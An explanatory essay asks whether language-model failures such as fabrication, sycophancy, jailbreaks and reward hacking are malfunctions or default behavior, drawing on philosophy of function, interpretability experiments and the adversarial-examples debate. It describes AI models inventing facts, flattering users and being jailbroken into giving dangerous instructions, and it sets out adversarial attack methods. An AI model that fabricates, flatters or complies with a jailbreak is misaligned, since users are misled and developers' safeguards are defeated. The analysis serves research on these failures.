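# AI failures as aberration or as default behavior: fabrication, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking

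## What separates a malfunction from ordinary operation in a trained model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, then train them further to work as assistants or as agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The models are useful, but they fail in ways most users have seen. In fabrication, more often called hallucination, a model states a plausible falsehood as fact. In sycophantic agreement, it drops a right answer when the user puts forward a wrong one. In a jailbreak, someone words a request so that the model complies even though its developer trained it to refuse. In reward hacking, the model earns a high score on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

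Some researchers explain these failures by looking for a part or process inside the network that went wrong. Others think the network did what its training made it do, and that people call the result a failure because they judge it by a standard of their own. The explanation affects the remedy, since it makes sense to repair a broken part, but a behavior that training rewards may need different training.

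In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, their paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

One can describe those answers as a misfire. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a misfire of this kind in the company's own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of components in that model is active by default and pushes toward a statement that there is too little information to answer. When the question concerns something familiar, other components suppress that push. If a name is familiar but nothing else about the person is, the suppression can still happen, and the model then invents an answer.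 Anthropic studied Claude, not DeepSeek, so this is only a possible explanation for the three birthdays.

Fabrications can also be described as ordinary guesses. Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking a hard exam. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a guess can only help, and developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla who was then at OpenAI, had already made a broader claim in a December 2023 post, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. Karpathy wrote that hallucination is all language models do, and that people use the word only when the output is false, even though "it's just the LLM doing what it always does."

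The misfire account is an example of the aberration view, the view that a failure comes from an identifiable part or process that departs from how the model normally works. Kalai and Karpathy hold versions of the default view, that a failure comes from the same operation that produces good outputs and counts as a failure only by an outside standard, such as truth, that the training signal did not fully encode. The two views overlap in practice. Anthropic wrote in the same article that training rewards hallucination "at a basic level", because a model must always guess the next word.

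### How developers train a model and how researchers look inside

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, so that it assigns a higher probability to whatever comes next. They do this by reducing the loss, the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens), where a token is a word or a piece of one. A network with only this training is called a base model. It continues text and has no particular tendency to be helpful or to admit ignorance. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or agent by training it on sample conversations, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for finished tasks.

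Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a long list of numbers, a vector h. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it, roughly

h(next layer) = h + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward block.

This running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, for instance from the user's question to the place where the answer starts. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Because every component adds its output to the same vector, a researcher can read or alter that vector between any two layers.

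Many properties of the text vary along a direction in the space of these vectors. If v is a direction of length one, h·v measures how much of the property is present. A probe is a simple classifier trained on recorded activations. It computes something like σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and returns the probability that, say, the coming answer is false. Steering changes behavior by altering the vector while the model runs, as in h′ = h + αv, where a positive α adds the property and a negative α reduces it. Ablation switches off part of the model's computation, such as a direction or an attention head. To ablate a direction, researchers subtract its component from the vector, giving h′ = h − (h·v)v. To ablate an attention head, they usually replace its output with zero or with its average.

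In one Anthropic experiment, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and "rabbit" was already active inside the model before the second line began. When the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" component, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In another experiment, Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the components for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and may introduce artifacts of its own.

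### What a malfunction requires

To call something a malfunction one needs a function for it to miss, and philosophers have two main accounts of where functions come from.

On the historical account, a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Larry Wright's "Functions" (1973) gave an influential version. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the heart's function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but that isn't their function because it doesn't explain why animals have them. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defended a more exact definition. Roughly, an item has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that actually did F, and it exists partly because they did. An item can also get its function from whatever produced it, if the producer has F as its own function and normally achieves F by making such items.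 The historical account is attractive for explaining malfunction because it allows a thing to have a function it can't perform, so a can opener too defective to open any can is still for opening cans.

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) defines function without reference to history. Relative to an analysis of what a system can do, a part has the function of doing φ if and only if it can do φ in that system and the analysis explains the system's capacity partly by that capability. Cummins's example is an assembly line, where a worker's function is whatever the worker does that explains how the line makes the product. Functions are therefore relative to the capacity under study, and a part that cannot do φ does not have φ as its function. Millikan objected that clouds would then have the function of making rain, relative to the water cycle, although clouds have no purpose.

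Millikan imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of a person that forms by chance. The double's heart pumps as well as the original's. It has the same function on Cummins's definition but none on Millikan's, because it has no history. The example shows a limit of interpretability research on neural networks. Researchers who examine weights and activations see the network's present state. From that they can establish functions in Cummins's sense, for instance that certain components suppress the "don't know" response, and that this helps explain how the model manages to answer questions. But they cannot find in the activations that the suppression *ought* not to happen for half-familiar names. Calling the suppression a misfire therefore applies a norm that has to come from how the network arose or from what somebody wanted.

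History does not settle the matter either, because a trained network has two histories. One is its training, which loosely resembles natural selection in that a pattern of weights persists because it lowered the loss or raised the reward. By that history, a component that produces plausible dates for unknown birthdays does what training kept it for. But the network is also an artifact, and Millikan holds that an artifact can take its function from its makers' purposes. If the makers wanted true answers, the same component fails. Paul Sheldon Davies argued that the historical account cannot allow for malfunction at all, because an item that lacks the selected capacity would not belong to the functional kind. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, conceded that the account needs adjusting and proposed new conditions for membership of the kind. In another essay Millikan called it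 "quite pointless" to argue over the one correct analysis of function, and for present purposes that seems right. Both notions are useful as long as a writer makes clear which one is meant.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, divide malfunction into two kinds. An artifact *dysfunctions* when it is less reliable or effective at its job than one may justifiably expect of its type, like a car's starter motor with missing teeth. It *misfunctions* when it does its job but also has some avoidable bad effect, like a camera that takes good pictures but overheats. They distinguish a program (the type) from its copies (the tokens), and argue that a copy cannot dysfunction because no copy performs worse than the others unless the hardware is at fault. If a programmer means to compute x × y but writes x + y by mistake, every copy will add correctly, so the error is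 in the programmer's design rather than in how the software runs.

The argument about copies applies well to trained models. Each copy of a given set of weights assigns the same probabilities to the same text, apart from small hardware differences, so a copy of DeepSeek-V3 that invents a birthday is no worse than the other copies. The type could still misfunction. Floridi and colleagues set three conditions for this: using the type typically produces a side effect, the side effect is a reason not to use it, and a comparable type could perform the same function without that side effect.

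Floridi and colleagues' comparison of a car and an oven bears on the dispute over AI failures. Few people would call a car's pollution a malfunction, but a model of gas range that scorched the floor beneath it plainly malfunctioned. They accept both verdicts and attribute the difference to whether the harm was avoidable, not to how rare it was. Ovens can cook without damaging floors, while an engine that burns fuel has to emit something. Harm counts as avoidable only if an alternative comparable in use is available without extraordinary effort, so the verdict may change as technology does. They expected exhaust to count as a misfunction once clean cars became cheap.

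By this criterion, a failure found in every language model on the market can still count as a malfunction if someone can build an equally useful model without it. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never fabricates, but it doesn't meet this condition because it is not equally useful. So the view that fabrication is default behavior is compatible with calling it a malfunction of language models as a type, though people who hold that view rarely notice this.

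de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, dispute the step that assigns every software failure to design. That step presupposes, they argue, that engineers have complete control over what a machine does through a self-contained piece of software. Real programs are too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many other people and processes take part in running them. Their argument concerns ordinary software. It looks stronger still for neural networks, whose weights nobody writes. *Arachne* (2019), which introduced a method for repairing image classifiers and other networks, raised the same puzzle from the engineering side. Programmers commit faults in code, whereas the misbehavior of a network emerges from training, and its makers expect some of it. Is there a fault in the network at all? The researchers left that question open and treated a practical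 problem as more pressing: they could not compile a benchmark of the causes of such misbehavior. In place of one, they tested their method on networks that they had deliberately trained too little, and on the errors left over after full training.

### What plays the part of the design

In the x + y case, it is clear what the program should have computed, so Floridi and colleagues can go through the steps from specification to algorithm to code and ask which one introduced the mistake. For a language model, at least three things could count as the design, and whether the invented birthday is a malfunction depends on which one is used.

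One possible standard is the loss, or the reward in post-training, which is precise and did shape the network. By this standard, a plausible guess is mostly what the developer trained the model to produce. However, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a base model that perfectly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. An invented date therefore falls short of the ideal minimum loss, but not of what training on a realistic amount of text can be expected to achieve.

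A malfunction could also be defined as behavior the developer did not intend. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses Ortega and Maini's distinction between the *ideal specification*, which is what the designer had in mind, and the *design specification*, which is what the designer implemented, including the training environment, the reward function and the learning algorithm. Undesired behavior can come from the gap between them. This definition captures people's complaint about fabrication. But intent is vague, and developers want several things at once. For example, a developer may want a model to answer hard questions, sound confident and never be wrong, but no model could do all three.

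Several companies also publish documents that describe how their assistants should behave. A published specification is more definite than an unwritten intention, and outsiders can hold the company to it, but it is written in prose and leaves some cases open to judgment. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) contrasts machine learning with tax software, where a computed return is either correct or wrong. Engineers have no comparable rule for deciding which captions are correct for every picture. A rule against stating falsehoods is closer to the tax case when applied to birthdays than when applied to flattery, because people disagree about how much encouragement is too much.

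Training data make it harder to tell a malfunction from ordinary operation. *Miscomputation in software* (2017), an essay in dialogue form, discusses an output of Google Translate that looked like an error. One speaker says the system followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Another replies that this is true only if the specification was to run that algorithm on whatever text the internet supplied, and it is doubtful that Google wanted that. The data then need a specification too, which has to keep changing as surprises come in.

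There is no single correct choice among the three candidates for a model's design. Writers who call a failure a bug have usually chosen intent, and those who call it expected behavior have usually chosen the loss. Much of the disagreement is over this choice, which no experiment on the network will settle.

### Three questions that come apart

It helps to ask separately whether training favors a behavior, whether separable parts of the model's computation produce it, and whose standard makes it a failure. A part is separable if researchers can remove or change it in a way that changes the failure but leaves other behavior nearly the same.

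Suppose a small quiz network answers questions about birthdays. One part always proposes a date. A second part replaces that date with "I don't know" unless it receives at least one of two signals. The first signal indicates that the network has stored the date, and the second indicates only that the name is familiar. The trainers give one point for a right date and nothing for a wrong date or an "I don't know". On 400 questions with familiar names and no stored date, random guessing earns about 1.1 points on average (400/365), while answering "I don't know" earns zero. Training therefore slightly favors the familiar-name signal. If a researcher then cuts that signal, the network stops inventing dates and still gives the stored birthdays correctly. Training rewarded this failure, and a separable part of the network caused it.

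The standard can change while the network stays the same. If the graders start taking off a point for each wrong date, guessing on those 400 questions, which the old scoring rule rewarded, lowers the score by about 398 points on average. People who cared about truth objected to the guesses under both rules.

So a failure that training rewards can still have a separable mechanism, and finding that mechanism does not show that training went wrong. For the aberration view to hold, the removable part must also depart from how the model normally works. The familiar-name signal in the quiz network does not, because it is part of the network's ordinary operation.

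### Five tests of a separable mechanism

Researchers who say that they have found the mechanism of a failure may have shown quite different things. Five tests are worth keeping apart.

Detection means identifying a failure from the model's activations. If a probe predicts false answers well on new examples, the activations contain the relevant information in a simple form, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Similarly, a doctor can learn a lot about circulation from heart sounds, even though the sounds don't move the blood. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the failure, such as the obscurity of the topic.

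To test whether a component causes a failure, researchers change the component and check whether the failure changes. When Anthropic switched on the "known answer" components for a made-up person, Michael Batkin, Claude quite consistently claimed that he played chess. This shows that the components can produce a fabrication. To learn whether they produce the fabrications that users encounter, researchers must also suppress them in cases where the model fabricated without intervention. Another problem is that strong steering can push activations to values that no ordinary prompt would cause. Ablating a component may also change nothing even if the component contributes to the failure, because a redundant one can compensate. Similarly, Cummins notes that a person with two healthy kidneys can lose the left one and still clear waste from the blood, although clearing waste is what the left kidney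 does.

Selectivity concerns how much accuracy or useful behavior is lost when the failure is removed. Of the five tests, this one bears most directly on the choice between the views, since a failure that comes from the same operation as good outputs should be hard to remove without damage. One of Anthropic's examples seems to fit this description. After a jailbreak got Claude to begin giving dangerous instructions, components that usefully keep sentences grammatical and consistent helped it continue to the end of the sentence. But low collateral damage does not prove that a failure is an aberration, as the quiz network shows, and researchers can measure the damage only on the tasks they think to try.

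A failure passes the test of unique location if its mechanism sits in one place. If ablating a single head or direction removes the failure and ablating comparable ones does not, a repair has a clear target. Many real capacities are not localized this way. Anthropic found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. Cummins makes a similar point about brains, whose hemispheres duplicate some of each other's mechanisms and whose wiring differs between individuals. A mechanism can be real even if it is spread out or duplicated, so failing this test makes repair harder but does not show that the parts don't exist.

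The most common problem with findings from a handful of prompts is that they don't transfer to new settings. A component that contributes to a failure should also matter for other topics, wordings and languages, and a general claim about language models requires tests on other models. In one encouraging case, Claude used the same core components for smallness and oppositeness when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Researchers whose finding doesn't transfer may have found one of several routes to the same failure. Successful transfer indicates a more general mechanism, but doesn't establish whether that mechanism is defective.

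A part can also pass these tests but explain little. Cummins gives the example of "circulatory noise", the sound of the whole circulatory system, which can be analyzed into the sounds of its parts. The analysis is true but nearly pointless, because the parts do the same kind of thing as the whole. An analysis is more useful when the parts are simpler than the capacity, differ from it in kind, and produce it through some organization. If researchers know only that increasing a "fabrication direction" increases fabrication, their analysis resembles that of circulatory noise. The gate that weighs familiarity against a tendency to decline explains more, because neither of those is itself a fabrication.

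### Default at which stage?

The word "default" is confusing because it means different things at different stages of training. A base model's default is to continue the text with something plausible, and Karpathy's remark fits it well. The news site The Decoder reported that even Karpathy accepted that hallucinations can be a problem in an assistant built on such a model. Anthropic found that Claude, after post-training, declines to answer questions by default and answers only when something suppresses that response. An invented answer can therefore be default behavior for the base model and a departure from the default for the assistant.

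If a model guesses by default, the part that researchers can isolate may be the safeguard. Post-training adds a mechanism for declining to answer to a network that guesses, and the model fabricates when that mechanism fails. Developers also add the refusal of harmful requests. A researcher who ablates such a safeguard and sees the failure return has shown that the safeguard is separable, but the guessing may still run through most of the network, in the same computation that produces correct answers.

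## Adversarial images and the dispute over bugs and features

Researchers had a similar dispute over image classifiers several years earlier and found ways to test it. An image classifier is a network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "dog" or "plane". More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that they could make a good classifier give a wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that people see no difference. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. Jailbreaks are the nearest equivalent for language models.

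Suppose a classifier f gives a picture x its correct label y. An adversarial example is a picture x + δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y, where the change δ stays within a size limit ε. A common limit lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, finds the tiny change to the pixels that would most increase the probability of a chosen wrong label, makes that change, trims the total back to the limit, and repeats. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran 100 such steps against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy was 94.1% on clean pictures and 0.7% under attack.

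### Patterns that predict a label but that people do not see

Before 2019, researchers tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations caused by the huge number of possible images or by chance patterns in the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that classifiers learn patterns that really predict the label. People don't see these patterns, so they don't notice when an attacker changes them.

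"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines its terms for a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function φ that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, that is, if the average of y·φ(x) is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful after the worst change δ an attacker may make to each picture, so that the average of the lowest value of y·φ(x + δ) is also above zero. A useful but non-robust feature helps on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can reverse it with a small δ. Standard training minimizes a loss that depends only on how well the features predict the label, so it favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

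### The relabeling experiment

To find out whether adversarial examples contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They chose a target class for every training picture and perturbed the picture until the classifier gave it the target label.
3. They relabeled the perturbed picture with the target class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "frog".
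4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on the original test pictures, with correct labels and no perturbations.

To a person, the new training set looks like a collection of mistakes. In one version the researchers chose the targets at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one on the list, so every dog became a "frog" and every cat a "deer". They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, with these accuracies on clean test pictures:

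| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would get 10%. The fixed-target result is more telling, because a classifier that had learned from what people see in those pictures would label clean dogs as frogs and score close to zero. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and the patterns in them must also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class. If the attack had only exploited quirks of the original network, learning them would not have helped the new one classify clean pictures.

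This is good evidence for the default view. The attacker reverses patterns that the classifier also uses to get ordinary pictures right, and training rewards the classifier for using them. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon, because people chose the notion of similarity by which the altered dog is still the same picture. But people may be able to detect some of what classifiers pick up. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes a study in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

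One objection concerned what the new classifier had learned. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that with random targets the attack can add faint traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 points of the classifier's 88% accuracy. This explanation fails with fixed targets, because the robust features still point to the wrong answer.

Wallace (2019) showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the perturbations weren't necessary. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new classifier trained on these unaltered, mislabeled pictures scored 49.7% on the clean test. Wallace called this a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) largely accepted this description in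 *Discussion and Author Responses*. They argued that the features pass from one network to the other, and that the new network could not do well on clean pictures unless those features were useful. They added that imitation alone can't be the explanation, because another critic had built a set of mislabeled pictures that fooled one network but taught the next nothing useful.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

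That critic was Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran suspected that the standard attack picks up useful patterns because of how it searches. For example, planes usually appear against a blue background, so an attack that turns a "dog" into a "plane" may make the picture slightly bluer. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more classifiers from different random starting weights and had the attack minimize

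L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where L is the loss, f is the classifier under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others. The attack then looks for a change that fools f while the others still give the correct label.

Both attacks fooled f more than 98% of the time. On a freshly trained classifier, the standard examples produced the intended wrong label 52.1% of the time and the new ones 0.8%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabeling experiment with fixed targets. Training on standard adversarial examples gave 23.7% accuracy on clean pictures, and training on the new ones gave 2.5%. The classifier trained on the new ones had learned what a person would learn from those labels, such as calling dogs frogs, and it scored 75.9% when the test labels were shifted in the same way.

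The same replication is a reason for some caution about the original result. Even with the standard attack, the new classifier agreed with the shifted labels more often than with the correct ones (40.4% against 23.7%). When Nakkiran measured the size of the perturbation differently, the classifier agreed more often with the correct labels (33.2% against 27.3%). How much a new network learns from the hidden patterns evidently depends on how the perturbations are made.

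Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. The pictures are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a large network trained to 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training set changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels. This looks like a bug by the standard of performance on new pictures, but only by that standard, because fitting the wrong labels lowered the training loss.

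The two findings are compatible because a classifier can follow real regularities that people ignore and also have bugs that come from its random starting weights or from noise in its training set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that adversarial examples would remain even if the bugs were fixed, and that they had never meant to deny that bugs exist.

Crawford and colleagues later estimated how common each kind is. They attacked one classifier and checked how four others, which differed only in their random starting weights, responded to the altered picture. If the others responded less than a tenth as much as they would to a real change of class, the example was probably a bug. By this cutoff, about 40% of successful examples were bugs when changes to the picture were limited to 3/255, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs need smaller changes, and the standard attack mostly alters useful features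 when larger changes are allowed.

The two kinds also respond to different repairs. Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights shift slightly, cut the share of bugs at 3/255 to about 16%, and earlier work had found that it did so without lowering accuracy on clean pictures. However, it did not change the size of the perturbation needed to alter the useful features. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, roughly quadrupled that size but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. These results would be expected if bugs are separate from the classifier's normal operation and non-robust features are part of it.

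### The superposition account

None of these experiments explains what happens inside the network. A more recent account starts from the fact that an activation vector with n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent many more features than that if their directions overlap slightly, which works as long as few features are active at once. This is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a reading along the direction of feature j gives

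aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The total interference from other features is usually small, but an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their interference adds up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean pictures did. But Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so the causal evidence comes from the toy networks.

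In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that all 1,000 attacks on a small network failed when it had as many dimensions as classes. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked. An attack on one network also fooled another 5% of the time if the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98% of the time if correlations in the data had forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement of features. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but not the only possible cause.

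This account fits the relabeling result, since the perturbations would contain mixtures of useful features from which a new network can learn. It doesn't fully support either side of the dispute. The vulnerability comes from how the network stores features, so the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. But there is no defective part to remove, because superposition also lets a network represent as much as it does. Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause, making a network more robust will always reduce its capacity.

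Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to join the two accounts. The paper used a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones, which represented non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint ones, which reduced superposition. This result is partly built into the setup, because the attacks were several times larger than the maximum value of a faint feature.

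Other researchers have qualified the claim that non-robust features are useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features are of little use to networks trained without labels, such as those that learn by filling in hidden parts of images. They called the features shortcuts tied to one way of training. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which these features seem to mislead standard classifiers. In support of the original claim, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the relabeling experiment to medical images.

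*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a rival explanation of why networks are so easy to fool. It estimates that the images a standard CIFAR-10 classifier confidently assigns to a class vary along about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of that class. Almost any picture is therefore close to one the classifier would confidently label as a cat. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, though this correlation can't show which causes which. Both kinds of adversarial example are well established, but their origin inside the network is still in dispute, and no one has built a classifier as robust as human vision.

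### A counterpart for language models

In the relabeling experiment, researchers treated a model's failures as correct answers, trained a different model on them, and checked whether that model got better at the ordinary task. Inspecting the original network could not have shown whether the patterns behind those failures were useful, because a pattern is useful only if it also occurs in real photographs.

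A researcher could try the same with fabrication by collecting birthplaces that one language model has invented, training a second model on them, and testing it on people whose real birthplaces are on record. Most of the invented birthplaces would be false. But if the first model guesses from names, the second might learn that people called Kowalski are often born in Poland, and do better than a copy trained on the same birthplaces shuffled among the people. The inventions would then come from regularities that also produce correct answers. If the second model did no better than the copy, the inventions would look more like quirks of the first model.

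The two models should not share a base model, because a gain in the birthplace test might then reflect the first model's peculiarities. Anthropic has described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model that prefers cats may come to prefer cats too. This happened only when both had the same base model. The effect may be narrower than it first appeared, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute.

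Two easier checks on image classifiers also have language-model counterparts. The first is whether a failure survives small changes to the input. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped, rotated or recolored their pictures, standard adversarial examples kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, whereas examples built not to transfer went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. For language models, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reworded each failing prompt in 20 ways, sampled 100 responses to each version, and found that the failures persisted.

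The other check is whether independently trained models fail in the same way. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), filters learned from one model's errors also caught other models' errors in summaries, where all the models tended to leak names. The filters transferred poorly for descriptions of molecules. But language models share much of their training text, and developers use similar methods, so a shared failure may just reflect shared training. Testing whether the pattern behind it is also useful would still require training a new model on the failures.

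## Why training produces fabricated answers

The best argument that fabrication is default behavior is mathematical and doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. Kalai and colleagues made it in the 2025 paper with the three wrong birthdays, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that pretraining leads a base model to produce some false statements even if all its training text is true. Post-training could stop this, but developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

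### From judging statements to producing them

The proof links producing true statements to recognizing them. Every plausible statement a model might make on some subject belongs either to V, the set of valid statements, or to E, the set of errors. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. The error rate, err, is the probability that a statement sampled from the base model falls in E.

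The same model can also act as a judge. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training text and the other half come at random from E. The model's verdict is "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. Call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv, for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues proved that every model satisfies

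err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and those statements' share of the training text.

The model can make two kinds of mistake on the quiz, and each corresponds to errors in the text it generates. If it judges a false statement valid, it gave that statement a probability above 1/|E|. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. If the model instead rejects true statements, the link depends on calibration, which here means that the model gives rejected statements the same total probability as the training text does. Each valid statement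 among them gets at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This example leaves out "I don't know" as an answer for now. One date is right and 364 are wrong, so the cutoff is 1/364. Each date's probability is below that, so the model classifies every date as invalid. It therefore classifies the false half of the quiz correctly and the true half incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. Because no date is classified as valid, δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's real error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

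Suppose users ask about 1,000 people equally often, and the model has memorized 800 of their birthdays. It rejects the true dates for the other 200. Those dates are a fifth of the true half of the quiz, so err_iiv is 0.1 and the error rate is at least 0.2 − 1/364, or 19.7%.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements it classifies as valid, scaling all of them up would reduce its loss, so δ is small for a model near the minimum of its loss. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. They also note that the proof applies to any model that learns to match a distribution of text, whether or not it writes one word at a time.

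Missing facts are only one source of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A model receives such a word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before it answers, gets the count right. Models also repeat common human misconceptions, so *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against treating every wrong answer as a random guess.

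### Facts that appear only once

Applying the bound requires knowing how many facts a model has had no chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a naturalist's collection belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly will be a new species is also about a fifth. Similarly, the number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others never appear, and the model will get those wrong.

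So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem for N training examples holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, with "I don't know" as a second valid response, it is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear once divided by N. The correction for sample size is larger than the slogan suggests. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, 100 million examples give a minimum error rate of about 18%, but a million examples give less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so for large N the estimate is close to the best possible.

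The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the data helps to predict them. That is nearly true of birthdays but less true of birthplaces, which can sometimes be guessed from a surname. Country capitals fit the theory well, since they appear over and over and models rarely get them wrong. But models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which the theory doesn't explain. Authors list their publications in many places, so few references should be singletons. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database, which may be right but doesn't follow from the singleton theorem.

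### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

The discussion so far concerns base models, but chatbots still guess even though developers have had years to train them not to. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT proposed "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek proposed "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund.

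Kalai and colleagues blame right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess can only help. If a model has a probability c of being right, answering earns c points on average and declining earns zero. If the grader takes off t/(1 − t) points for an error, the expected score for answering becomes

c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 at this threshold, which is a slip, and the *Nature* version has 3.)

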